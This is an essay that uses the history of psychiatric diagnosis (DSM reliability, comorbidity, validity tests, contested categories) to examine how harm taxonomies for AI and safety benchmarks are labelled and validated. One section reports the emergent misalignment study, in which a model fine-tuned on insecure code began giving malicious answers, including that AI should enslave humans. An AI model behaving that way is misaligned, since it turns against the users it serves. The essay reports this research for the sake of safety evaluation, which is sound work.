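The DSM-5 trial team give the example of a patient who meets the criteria for PTSD, major depression, alcohol use disorder and generalised anxiety disorder. One clinician checks for all four and records them. Another decides that PTSD accounts for every symptom and records only that, so the two agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three.

The team suggest that this happened at the Houston site, where kappa was 0.69 for PTSD, 0.40 for alcohol use disorder and 0.25 for depression. Overlap was common there. Of the 39 patients in the group sampled for mild brain injury, 37 received a PTSD diagnosis from at least one clinician, a higher proportion than in the group sampled for PTSD (34 of 43). This was because the researchers had assigned patients who fitted several groups to the rarest one. The team's explanation is plausible, but the published tables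 don't show what the two clinicians recorded for the same patient.

With harm labels, it is easy to see how large the effect could be. Take 1,000 invented conversations, of which 300 involve only fraud, 300 only privacy and 400 both. Rater A marks every category that applies. Rater B marks only the main one, and always chooses fraud for the mixed cases. Both mark fraud on the same 700 conversations, so kappa for fraud is 1. For privacy, the result is very different:

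| | B: privacy | B: not privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: privacy** | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| **A: not privacy** | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| **Total** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 600 of the 1,000 conversations, so observed agreement is 0.60. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.31.

A builder who saw only the two kappas might rewrite the privacy definition, even though both raters understand it perfectly. All 400 disputed conversations also carry a fraud label, which suggests that the raters disagree about how to label conversations that fit both categories. If rater B had instead split the mixed cases evenly between fraud and privacy, kappa would be 0.60 for each category, and the builder might rewrite two sound definitions.

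Any consistent instruction solves the problem if both raters are given the same one. Kappa is 1 for both categories if both raters mark every category that applies, and also if both always choose fraud for the mixed cases. Agreement therefore can't show which instruction is better, even though the second removes 400 of the 700 privacy cases from the record, much as DSM-III's hierarchy removed anxiety disorders.

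### Replacing overlapping diagnoses with dimensions

Some researchers think the overlap itself is informative. They study it with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measures by a few underlying factors. Researchers have long used it to separate "internalising" problems, such as depression and phobias, from "externalising" ones, such as conduct disorder and addiction. But people with more of one tend to have more of the other. According to *Disruption of Epistemic Trust in Borderline Personality Disorder*, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues found that a single general factor explained mental disorders better than three broad ones did. They named it the p factor, and a higher score is associated with greater impairment.

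Pettersson (2025), in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, defends the idea with Swedish data, in which the factor predicted later suicidal thoughts, criminal convictions and overdoses even after accounting for narrower factors. Critics led by Eiko Fried argue that the general factor may amount to a count of diagnoses. In one survey, the factor and the count correlated at 0.99 in the first wave and 0.87 in the second. Pettersson answers that these figures are inflated because the critics' model assumed the count was unrelated to the narrower factors. Dropping that assumption in Swedish data cut the correlation from 0.74 to 0.57.

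The factor also seems to differ between studies. Across a dozen studies of young people, the strength of its link with three important symptom scales ranged from 0.17 to 0.87. Pettersson traces the eight weakest links to one Dutch dataset, and six of those to teachers' ratings. The factor therefore doesn't vary at random, but a supposedly general tendency can look different when a teacher does the rating instead of a parent.

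*Covariation among higher-order psychopathology dimensions is driven by nomorbidity and not comorbidity* (Watts, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Its sample was 11,868 American young people, most of whom were well. Among those with almost no internalising symptoms, each additional point on the internalising scale went with a 32% higher externalising score. Above about five points, the increase was only 7%. The correlation therefore came mostly from young people who had little of either problem, a state the researchers call "nomorbidity". The contrast is smaller in absolute terms, because 32% of a score near zero is a small amount. The finding still weakens the case for reading the correlation as a measure of how often disorders occur together.

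Harm data are open to the same mistake because most conversations are harmless. Suppose that, in 1,000 harmful conversations, fraud and privacy each apply to half and occur together in 250, as often as chance would predict. The correlation between the labels is zero. Adding 9,000 harmless conversations with neither label raises it to 0.47. The increase reflects only the number of conversations that involve neither harm, but it could be mistaken for a deep link between fraud and privacy. Ecologists avoid this problem by using measures that ignore places where the two species being compared are both absent. The equivalent here is the share of conversations with either label that have both. That share is 250 out of 750, or a third, whether or not the harmless conversations are included.

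The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) builds a whole classification from such correlations. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* describes over 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness, which sit beneath broader groups, then six spectra, then the general factor. A patient gets a profile of scores instead of a list of diagnoses, so the profile shows any overlap. This makes the system more complex, and *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* finds no conclusive evidence that using HiTOP in clinics improves patients' outcomes. Health systems also pay by ICD code, so HiTOP's developers had to write a tool that links its dimensions to the codes. Researchers don't yet measure the dimensions consistently either, according to *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection*. Even questionnaires about depression differ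 in how much weight they give to mood, thoughts and physical symptoms.

WHO took a simpler approach to personality disorders. Many patients met the criteria for several of ICD-10's separate types, so ICD-11 replaced them with a single diagnosis. Clinicians rate its severity as mild, moderate or severe, and may add traits such as detachment or disinhibition. A patient once diagnosed with three personality disorders might now have a single diagnosis of moderate personality disorder with two traits.

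The ICD-11 scheme removes overlap among personality disorders by definition, so a lower count of overlapping diagnoses isn't evidence of a better classification. In an online study, 163 professionals found the new scheme more useful than the old one for planning treatment and talking to patients, though people who volunteer for such a study may already favour the new manual. One of the old types partly survives as an optional "borderline pattern". But a doctor can learn the ICD-11 scheme in an afternoon, while HiTOP takes much longer to learn.

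### Four ways to label a mixed case

A taxonomy builder has similar options. Suppose the model refuses to write the bank email. A rater might record any of the following:

| Scheme | Record |
|---|---|
| One label | Fraud or privacy, as the rater sees it |
| All labels | Fraud and privacy |
| Priority rule | Fraud, because the rule ranks it above privacy |
| Separate axes | Topic: fraud and privacy. Harmful intent: yes. Harmful content: no. Severity of the request: 3 out of 4 |

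Giving each case one label takes little work, and the category totals add up to the number of cases. This works when categories rarely overlap, but otherwise each rater has to decide what a case is mainly about. The first DSM had this weakness, since reasonable psychiatrists could disagree about whether a patient's main problem was anxiety or depression.

Recording **all labels** that apply keeps the most information, but raters have to judge every category separately, and people tend to stop at the first one that fits, as Berlin and Swanda's annotators did. Asking raters a separate yes-or-no question for each category should help. MIT's incident tracker rates each incident in every harm category, so adding up the category totals would overstate the number of incidents. A safety benchmark that averages its category scores gives a prompt with three labels more influence than a prompt with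 one.

**Priority rules** give consistent labels and discard information. Cooper sorts the possible reasons for the DSM's exclusions into three groups, and each has a counterpart in harm labelling:

- *Pragmatic.* Both disorders are present, but recording the second serves no purpose. The DSM tells clinicians to diagnose pica, the eating of things that aren't food, alongside another mental disorder only if the eating needs attention of its own. A builder could likewise add a second label only when it would change what somebody does.
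- *Epistemic.* The second disorder may be present, but nobody can reliably tell. DSM-III didn't allow a diagnosis of schizophrenia in people with intellectual disabilities, presumably because delusions are hard to identify in somebody who has trouble communicating. If a user has garbled a request to get it past a filter, a rater may be able to label the evasion but should not guess the topic.
- *Metaphysical.* What looks like a second disorder is part of the first. A depressive episode in someone with bipolar disorder belongs to the bipolar disorder. Similarly, extortion always involves a threat, so a separate "threat" label adds nothing.

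The reasons can conflict, and Cooper shows that the DSM has no settled way to choose between them. Binge eating counts as a symptom of borderline personality disorder but can be diagnosed separately, probably because it needs its own treatment. Mild depression in schizophrenia usually gets no separate diagnosis, although it may need treatment too.

Pragmatic and epistemic rules also depend on the setting. A company with one review queue may need a single label for each case, while a company with separate fraud and privacy teams may need both labels. It is therefore safer for raters to record every label that applies and for software to pick the main one afterwards by a written rule. If the company reorganises its teams, it can change the rule and run it again, whereas a psychiatrist in 1990 couldn't recover anxiety diagnoses that nobody had recorded in 1982.

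**Separate axes** help when categories overlap because they mix different kinds of information. Many cases will fit all three categories in a list of "fraud", "malicious user" and "severe harm", since the first is a topic, the second an intent and the third a severity. Giving each its own axis removes that overlap, much as ICD-11 separates the severity of a personality disorder from its traits. A case can still fit two topics, such as fraud and privacy, so the topic axis still needs one of the other schemes. Each axis also needs its own test of whether raters agree.

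Most taxonomies should probably record all the topics by default and add separate fields for intent, content and severity. A small team that only needs to route complaints could reasonably use one label per case. The number of labels is a poor measure of severity because it depends on how finely the taxonomy divides each subject, so a clumsy phishing email might get four labels while a working recipe for a nerve agent gets one.

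### How often harm labels occur together

Figures comparable to those of the National Comorbidity Survey are hard to find for AI harms. MIT says one incident can cause several types of harm, but its description of the taxonomy gives no frequency. Berlin and Swanda scored three categories separately but published no rates of overlap between them.

Some categories overlap across taxonomies. HarmBench has separate tags for cybercrime, copyright, chemical and biological harm, and other illegal activity, while many other lists put most of these under "non-violent crime". Berlin and Swanda note that no two published taxonomies would combine the tags in the same way. A model's score on "non-violent crime" therefore depends on which tags the tester merges.

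Researchers could fill part of the gap by counting how often harm labels occur together in BeaverTails, an existing dataset that allows several labels for each question and answer. The counts would describe that dataset and its 14 categories, not ordinary traffic. Builders can publish a table for their own taxonomy that shows how many cases each pair of categories shares and what percentage of each category those cases make up. In the fraud and privacy example, the overlap is 400 cases, or 57% of each category. If 95% of phishing cases were also fraud but only 10% of fraud cases were phishing, phishing would probably belong beneath fraud as a subtype.

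### Whether harmful behaviour in models has a general factor

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The trained model began giving malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to questions that had nothing to do with code. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. In June 2025 a team at OpenAI reported that models with the same problem had a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. The team could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening this pattern. *Nature* published the work by Betley and colleagues in January 2026.

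Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one kind of harm produced others, which resembles a p factor for models. Their causal evidence is better than psychiatry's because they changed the training and observed the result, whereas the p factor comes from correlations across people.

But the harmful behaviours didn't always occur together. The model trained on insecure code was far less willing to carry out harmful requests than one trained to comply with them, so acting maliciously unprompted and obeying a malicious user are at least partly separate tendencies. Harmful behaviour also doesn't have to spread to other subjects. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice but behave normally elsewhere by penalising changes in its other answers.

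Insecure code in the training examples made the model malicious, but the same code didn't when the users in the examples requested it for a computer security class. A taxonomy that recorded each example's topic but not the user's intent would give both sets of examples the same label, although one was much more dangerous to train on.

The analogy with the p factor fails in a more basic way for most harm taxonomies, because they classify requests, outputs and events. A fake invoice and a bomb recipe are different kinds of text even if the same tendency in a model produces both, so a shared tendency is no reason to merge their categories or to expect one user to want both. It is a reason for a developer who trains a model on examples from one harm category to retest it on all the others, and also on questions that belong to none, since Betley's model gave malicious answers even to a user who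 was merely bored.

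## Checking that agreed categories track something real

Nurses who have good thermometers and count 38°C as a fever will agree almost perfectly about which patients have one, but they won't have identified a disease. One feverish patient may have influenza and another malaria, and a malaria drug will help only the second. In *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, Nesse and Stein (2012) describe fever and coughing as normal defences that many different problems can set off, so a doctor who finds one looks for the cause.

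A label's validity depends on what people use it to claim. "Fever" is valid as a label for a raised temperature, but not as the name of a single illness. Someone who labels a text "fraud" usually claims both that it has certain features and that texts like it help people steal, but agreement between raters supports only the first claim.

Labels need some agreement to be valid. DSM-II defined one kind of depression as an "excessive reaction" to a conflict or loss, and Nesse and Stein ask whether depression after the death of a favourite cat is excessive. If two clinicians answer differently, at least one label is wrong, and wrong labels weaken any correlation between the diagnosis and patients' later outcomes. When raters use a label equally often and make independent errors, its correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of kappa. The DSM-5 trials found a kappa of 0.28 for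 major depression, which would limit the correlation to about 0.53.

Low agreement doesn't show that a condition is imaginary. Doctors without a blood test may disagree about which feverish patients have malaria, even though malaria is real. Raising agreement can also make a category worse. Nesse and Stein expected removing the bereavement exclusion to do this, because a rule that ignores a patient's circumstances is easier to apply consistently but counts ordinary grief as illness.

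### The Robins and Guze validators

The St. Louis group, whose criteria DSM-III later built on, had a method for testing whether a diagnosis was valid. Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, proposed five kinds of work:

- **Clinical description.** Researchers record the symptoms, who gets them and what typically brings them on.
- **Laboratory studies.** They look for distinctive results in psychological tests, X-rays or post-mortems.
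- **Separation from other disorders.** They write exclusion criteria to remove patients who probably have something else.
- **Follow-up.** They check whether patients keep the same diagnosis and have similar outcomes.
- **Family studies.** They check whether the disorder is more common among patients' close relatives.

If any stage gives a poor result, the researchers revise the description. Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia and found that follow-up and family studies separated patients with a poor outlook from those with a good one. They concluded that the patients with a good outlook had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia. DSM-III similarly distinguished schizophrenia from schizophreniform disorder.

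Kendell and Jablensky (2003) pointed out in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* that Robins and Guze's method can help decide which disorder a patient has, but takes for granted that disorders are separate things. Robins and Guze thought that a disorder that runs in families is probably a distinct entity, but height also runs in families, and no natural boundary separates tall people from short ones. Kendell and Jablensky would look instead for a "zone of rarity", a gap between two conditions where few patients fall. Most attempts to find one had failed, but they thought researchers had seldom done the right kind of study.

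Later findings fitted the five tests poorly. According to *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, no laboratory abnormality is specific to any one psychiatric disorder, many patients' diagnoses change over time, and members of one family may have many different disorders.

The tests can also give conflicting results. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* (Rodríguez Puente, 2026) describes two schemes for dividing schizophrenia into subtypes. One had better reliability and did better in follow-up studies. The other, from ICD-9, gave diagnoses that were more stable over the long term and ran more strongly in families. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which results should count for more. The APA's current guide for proposed changes lists 11 validators, expanded from a list Kenneth Kendler published in 1980, and marks six as high priority without explaining the choice.

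### Reliability first, validity later

The DSM-III task force never applied the Robins and Guze method systematically. It knew that validity mattered but had little evidence to work with. Montero-Espinoza (2025), in *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, explains that the task force therefore left validation for later, hoping it would follow once clinicians agreed. The plan was reasonable, since researchers can hardly find the cause of a disorder if each hospital means something different by its name.

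Tyrer (2018) recounts in *Robert Spitzer's legacy* that Spitzer developed the DSM-III criteria by bringing together the experts in each field and continuing the meetings until they agreed, sometimes out of fatigue. These shared criteria made large surveys and trials across many hospitals possible. But 38 years after DSM-III, Tyrer saw only "the slightest furtive steps" towards independently verified diagnoses.

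In Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026), Ghaemi, who works for a drug company, and Ruffalo describe the failure in stronger terms. They write that DSM-III turned 14 valid diagnoses into 292, though other counts of DSM-III are lower, and they call the additional 278 invalid. That goes too far, because a diagnosis that nobody has validated may still turn out to be sound. They have a better case when they object that later editions kept most of these diagnoses without the evidence that was supposed to follow.

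The DSM's success may have slowed the search for better categories. Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), called the manual an unintended "epistemic prison". Researchers recruited patients by DSM category, so their studies could compare people with and without a diagnosis but were unlikely to reveal a better way of grouping them. People also began to treat the categories as established diseases, although DSM-IV's introduction warned against this. A harm taxonomy can have the same effect once other tools copy its categories.

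### The NIMH's break with the DSM

In 2013, weeks before DSM-5 appeared, NIMH director Thomas Insel announced that the institute would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories" (Scientific American, *Psychiatry in Crisis!*). His statement, republished by The Health Care Blog as *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), praised the manual's reliability but criticized its validity. Insel wrote that grouping patients by symptoms was like basing a diagnostic system on the nature of chest pain or the quality of fever.

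Insel had no replacement ready. In a passage that Mad in America quotes, he admitted that nobody could yet design a system based on biological markers "because we lack the data". On 14 May he and the APA's president-elect issued a joint statement about their organisations' shared interests.

The NIMH's alternative was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework for collecting the missing data. It starts from basic functions, such as responses to threat and reward, instead of diagnoses. Researchers study each function across the range from normal to severely disturbed, using evidence from genes, brain circuits, behaviour and people's own reports. For example, a study might group people whose amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, responds unusually strongly, whatever their diagnoses.

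Critics say that RDoC has produced little that doctors can use. *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. Perlis had GPT-4 Turbo classify 8,897 NIMH grants from 2003 to 2023, worth $17.7 billion. Grants for research that cut across diagnoses, as RDoC encourages, led to about 2.4 more papers each than other grants, but their odds of producing a patent were 63% lower. We would expect this pattern if the work interested scientists more than it helped develop treatments. But only 229 grants led to any patent, many useful treatments need none, and research across diagnoses includes more than RDoC research. Perlis also didn't measure benefits to patients.

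Montero-Espinoza argues that dropping diagnoses doesn't solve the problem if symptoms have it too. Anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, is a typical target for research across diagnoses. Yet the same person could count as having it on one questionnaire and not on another, and the designers of one well-known scale tried to exclude the kind found in depression.

RDoC's defenders answer that it is a research framework and was never a diagnostic system, as *New diagnosis in psychiatry* stresses. It therefore doesn't have to replace the DSM, but it should still help patients eventually. It could do so through drug trials. *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* argues that trials that recruit by diagnosis mix patients with different biology, so a drug that helps some of them can look ineffective on average.

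Biological research has produced some candidates for better groupings. In *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), Aftab describes one that an American Psychiatric Association (APA) committee is considering. About 27% of patients with depression have a raised blood marker of inflammation, and they seem to respond better to certain antidepressants than to the most commonly prescribed kind. But the committee accepts that, outside Alzheimer's disease, no biological marker is yet accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes a process for adding such markers as the evidence improves.

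### Useful categories that aren't natural kinds

A natural kind is a grouping that exists whether or not anyone classifies it, such as gold. The committee planning the next DSM accepts that the manual's diagnoses aren't natural kinds, and defends them on practical grounds. A doctor has to choose from a limited set of treatments today and can't wait for science to find the true boundaries between disorders.

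Kendell and Jablensky worked out this defence in detail. They would call a diagnosis valid only if a zone of rarity surrounds it or if it has a distinctive underlying abnormality, as Down's syndrome does. Few psychiatric diagnoses meet either condition, but many are still useful, in the sense quoted in *Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses*, because they give "nontrivial information about prognosis and likely treatment outcomes". Schizophrenia may have no clear boundary with other disorders, but a doctor can still use the diagnosis to help predict the course of the illness and choose a treatment.

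High blood pressure shows how well a category defined by its usefulness can work. Blood pressure varies continuously, and doctors set the threshold for treatment where it helps to prevent heart disease. Aftab complains that the DSM's thresholds don't clearly achieve anything similar. Ghaemi and Ruffalo reject usefulness as a defence altogether, comparing an invalid manual to a dictionary full of false definitions. Blood pressure is a good counterexample, but only because researchers measured the effects of treatment at different levels. Claims that a category is useful therefore need evidence as much as claims that it is natural.

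Aftab suggests that the DSM should report how well clinicians agree on each diagnosis, how stable it is and what it predicts. Schizophrenia has far more support than disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, yet the manual presents both with the same apparent authority. A harm taxonomy could publish the same kind of information for each category.

### What safety benchmarks measure

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests to see how well their scores connect to real harm. They searched the main conferences and preprints, had one author code each test and another check the coding, and stopped when further tests showed no new patterns.

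| What the benchmark does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only known risks, with predetermined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions or measures in an outside framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

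The 38% is a generous estimate of how many benchmarks have evidence of validity, because a benchmark can qualify by citing a regulation. A regulation shows that somebody in authority objects to a kind of output, but not that the output causes damage. Yu and colleagues describe most scores as proxies for proxies. A test's designer turns "safety" into a set of prompts and then scores the answers. Usually nobody checks the score against events outside the test, so halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to its users.

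Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that some categories combine very different things. When other researchers took prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" and grouped them by how they worked, operational planning and fictional role-play formed separate clusters. This gives a builder a reason to test the two separately, though it doesn't show which is more dangerous.

A calculation in the same paper shows that two categories with nearly equal refusal rates can differ widely in exposure. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, refused 50% of the test prompts about sexual content and 49% of those about violence and extremism. In WildChat, the collection of real conversations, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and violence and extremism 0.79%. Multiplying each share by the fraction of test prompts that GPT-4o didn't refuse gives about 30 unrefused queries per 1,000 for sexual content and 4 for violence and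 extremism. This assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, and it counts every answer as a failure. It also ignores severity, so the rarer category could still cause more harm.

### Four kinds of evidence for a harm category

Recorded incidents are the nearest equivalent of a follow-up study. Testing a category means checking whether conversations with its label lead to harm more often than similar conversations without it. Counting the incidents in each category isn't enough, because a coder can sort incidents into almost any set of categories. For a category such as biological weapons, a lack of recorded incidents may mean only that the safeguards have worked or that nobody has tried yet.

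**Expert estimates** can help where incidents are rare. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations might cost a chatbot company with 1,000 daily users. They multiply five figures, each from a different source:

- GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on a copyright test, 0.6%
- the share of real queries that use known tricks to get past safeguards, about 1%
- the ratio of copyright lawsuits to takedown notices, about 0.2%
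- the number of queries a year, 3.65 million
- a typical court award, $31,591

The product is about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. Most attempts to trick a model have nothing to do with copyright, which makes the estimate too high, but people can also ask for copyrighted text without any trick, which makes it too low. The award is a more serious problem, because court awards vary enormously and an expected loss should be calculated from the average award, not the typical one. The paper's figures suggest that awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If they do, the average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected cost is nearly $180,000. The method is still worth using because each assumption can be checked and corrected in this way. But it estimates the company's legal bill, and the losses to writers and artists could be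 quite different.

Model behaviour can show whether the requests in a category belong together. If a model refuses nearly all requests of one kind within a category and answers nearly all of another, an average score describes neither kind. Consistent behaviour is limited evidence that a category is sound, because developers train models on harm labels, and a model may treat two kinds of request alike only because those labels grouped them. Similarly, studies that recruited by DSM category tended to preserve the DSM's groupings. Yu and colleagues add that safety scores may partly reflect a model's general ability.

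**Usefulness for choosing a safeguard** corresponds to a patient's response to treatment. A category passes this test if knowing that a request belongs to it helps a developer choose a safeguard that works. Developers can check this by experiment, without waiting for harm to occur. This kind of evidence is probably the best for a refusal policy, whereas an incident record depends more on the first kind. As in psychiatry, the different kinds of evidence may conflict, and the taxonomy's builder must then decide which matters most for its purpose.

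### Whether a rule can be valid

One could object that all four tests misunderstand what a harm category is. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is neither true nor false, but the people who set it have to justify it to those who must obey it. Similarly, a company might forbid help with covert tracking because people have a right not to be watched, and that reason would hold even if a victim never found out and suffered no further harm. Nobody could discover that covert tracking is really two conditions with different causes, as researchers might with schizophrenia.

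But the people who set speed limits usually also claim that the limits save lives, and anyone can check this by counting crashes before and after. Most harm categories rest on similar claims. The developer believes that certain answers help people do damage and that withholding them prevents some of it. If a determined user can find the same instructions on the first page of a search, withholding them may not prevent any damage.

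The objection also depends on psychiatry being more purely factual than it is. Rodríguez Puente argues that validating a diagnosis always involves value judgements, for example about how much evidence is enough. The objection rules out a search for natural kinds among harms, but claims about prevention can still be tested. A builder should record which sort of reason each category rests on and, if the reason is prevention, what result would count against the category.

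### A validity check for covert tracking

In this hypothetical example, the covert tracking category from the discussion of boundaries is meant to prevent such tracking. It covers at least two kinds of request, one for help with hidden software on a phone and another for help with a hidden tracker in a car. The builder decides in advance that the category fails if it doesn't distinguish conversations that led to tracking from those that didn't, or if withholding help makes no difference to whether tracking occurs. The numbers below are invented.

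The builder obtains 60 conversations that preceded confirmed cases of tracking, some involving phones and some cars, and adds 60 conversations about location from the same months with no known link to harm. Raters who don't know which are which apply the label to 48 of the first group and 12 of the second. The odds of a label are 48/12 = 4 in the first group and 12/48 = 0.25 in the second, so they are 16 times as high in the first. Because the builder chose the sizes of the two groups, this comparison can't show what share of labelled conversations in ordinary use lead to harm.

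In nine of the 12 missed cases, the victim had once agreed to share their location and later wanted to stop. The raters left these cases out because the definition covers tracking a person "who hasn't agreed to it". The builder rewrites the definition to cover tracking anyone who doesn't currently agree to it, and plans to test the new wording on fresh cases.

Next, security engineers and people who support stalking victims read a sample of answers and judge whether each answer adds much to what a product manual explains. The builder also measures how often five models refuse each kind of request. Finally, 120 volunteers try to track a consenting partner using equipment the builder provides. Within each method, half the volunteers get a model that helps fully and half get one that withholds practical help.

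| Result | Phone software | Car tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that add much to the manual | 70% | 10% |
| Requests the models refuse | 91% | 38% |
| Volunteers who succeed with full help | 21 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Volunteers who succeed when the model withholds help | 9 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

For phones, withholding help lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 63. For cars, it lowers the rate by 3 points, with an interval from a 13-point increase to a 20-point reduction. The trial is too small to rule out a modest benefit from withholding help with cars, but there may be none, because the experts' ratings suggest that most buyers can follow the manual.

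The builder can keep a single category for counting incidents, since both methods appear among the confirmed cases. A safety test should report the two refusal rates separately, because their average of about 65% describes neither. The refusal policy also needs to treat the two methods differently. The evidence supports withholding help with phone software. For car trackers, the builder could run a larger trial, test another safeguard, or keep the rule because a company shouldn't assist a stalker, even one who would succeed without its help. That last reason may be a good one, but it isn't prevention, so the builder would then have to change the reason recorded for the category.

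## Deciding contested categories

Evidence can count against a category without settling whether to drop it. Someone still has to choose the standard the category must meet and decide when to act. The best-known decision of this kind in psychiatry is the APA's removal of homosexuality from the DSM in 1973.

### How the APA removed homosexuality

The first DSM listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" and the second as a "sexual deviation". Psychiatrists who thought it an illness had mostly studied people who came to them for treatment, while researchers outside psychiatry studied the wider population, as Drescher recounts in *Out of DSM* (2015). Alfred Kinsey's surveys (1948 and 1953) found that homosexuality was much more common than psychiatrists believed. Clellan Ford and Frank Beach reported in 1951 that it occurred in many cultures and in other animals. In 1957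 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more disturbance among the gay men.

American psychiatrists mostly ignored this work until activists brought it to them. The decision then went through six stages:

1. Gay and lesbian activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971.
2. The APA gave them a hearing. At a 1971 panel, Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings described the stigma that the diagnosis caused. They returned in 1972 with John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist who appeared in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because he feared for his career.
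3. Spitzer looked for what the manual's disorders had in common. He concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or a general impairment in social functioning, and that homosexuality often caused neither.
4. Supporters and opponents of removal debated the question at the 1973 annual meeting.
5. Several APA committees reviewed the proposal, and on 15 December 1973 the trustees voted to remove the diagnosis.
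6. Opponents, many of them psychoanalysts, petitioned for a referendum. About 10,000 members voted, and 58% upheld the trustees' decision.

Accounts of the fifth stage differ. According to Drescher, the Nomenclature Committee, which was responsible for the manual, agreed that homosexuality in itself was not a disorder. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*, write that Spitzer expected to lose in that committee, so he bypassed it and won the support of three other committees.

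In place of homosexuality, the APA introduced "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex and wanted to change. DSM-III renamed it "ego-dystonic homosexuality" in 1980. These diagnoses gave a medical justification to therapies that tried to make gay people heterosexual. Critics asked whether somebody unhappy about their race or height had a mental disorder too, and the APA dropped the diagnosis in 1987.

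Spitzer's test was partly to blame for the compromise. The criterion was whether a condition caused distress, no matter where the distress came from, so a man who was miserable because his family had rejected him could still qualify for a diagnosis.

### Science decided by vote, or corrected by evidence?

Opponents of the removal have often complained that a vote cannot settle a scientific question. Drescher answers that the opponents themselves had asked for the vote, and that members voted on whether to support the trustees' decision, not directly on the diagnosis. The first point shows that the opponents were inconsistent, but voting could still be a bad method. The second point makes little difference, because members knew that overturning the decision would restore the diagnosis.

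Zachar and Kendler give a better defence by comparing the case with astronomers' vote in 2006 to stop calling Pluto a planet. Pluto's defenders had accepted a vote as a sign of informed consensus, but after they lost, they complained that only a few hundred astronomers had taken part. Scientists already use something like voting when they review grants and papers. Zachar and Kendler think voting is reasonable when the evidence doesn't settle a question that can't wait, as long as the voters are well informed and the procedure is fair. Astronomers could have left Pluto's status open without much harm, but psychiatrists needed a decision so they could diagnose patients and bill insurers.

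Evidence alone doesn't explain the decision either, because Hooker's study was already 16 years old when the trustees voted. The research also couldn't settle the question by itself. Showing that homosexuality is common and occurs in animals doesn't show that it isn't a disorder, since the same is true of tooth decay, which is a disease. Hooker's result was more relevant, and 30 men are enough to refute a claim that all gay men are disturbed. But a psychoanalyst who regarded heterosexuality as the only healthy outcome could accept all of Hooker's scores and still call homosexuality a disorder.

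Spitzer's definition filled that gap. He defended it by arguing that if homosexuality was a disorder because it was less than ideal, then religious fanaticism, racism and male chauvinism would have to be disorders too. The protests mattered because they made psychiatrists look at old evidence and meet the people it described. Spitzer attended a secret meeting of gay psychiatrists and came away wanting to help them.

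The hearing and the use of one test for every disorder are worth copying. Bypassing a committee that might reject a proposal is harder to recommend, since it would work equally well for a bad one.

Opponents also disputed the choice of experts, objecting that the Nomenclature Committee had no specialists in homosexuality. But many of those specialists had built their careers on treating it as an illness and had a stake in keeping the diagnosis. An AI developer has a similar problem when it asks its cybersecurity staff how dangerous cyberattack material is.

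### Veterans and post-traumatic stress disorder

Vietnam veterans, unlike the activists of 1973, wanted a diagnosis added. The first DSM included "gross stress reaction", which covered soldiers after combat, but the second edition dropped it. From 1970, veterans in New York met in discussion groups with the psychiatrists Chaim Shatan and Robert Jay Lifton, who described a delayed reaction to combat that included nightmares and emotional numbness.

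The sociologist Wilbur Scott recounts the campaign for a PTSD diagnosis in *PTSD in DSM-III* (1990). When the veterans' allies learned that the APA planned no combat-related diagnosis, they formed a working group, collected case histories, and joined forces with clinicians who had treated survivors of concentration camps and disasters. Spitzer was sceptical at first, but members of the group joined the committee that drafted the diagnosis, and PTSD entered DSM-III in 1980.

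The veterans had a practical reason to want the diagnosis, because without it they struggled to get treatment or compensation for an illness that appeared long after discharge. That gave critics reason to suspect exaggeration. A large government survey in the late 1980s estimated that 15% of the men who had served in Vietnam currently had PTSD. In 2006 Bruce Dohrenwend and colleagues checked the survey against military records, applied stricter criteria and lowered the figure to 9%. They found little sign that veterans had exaggerated, and PTSD was more common among those who had seen heavier combat. The campaigners were therefore right about the link with combat, though the first estimate was probably too high.

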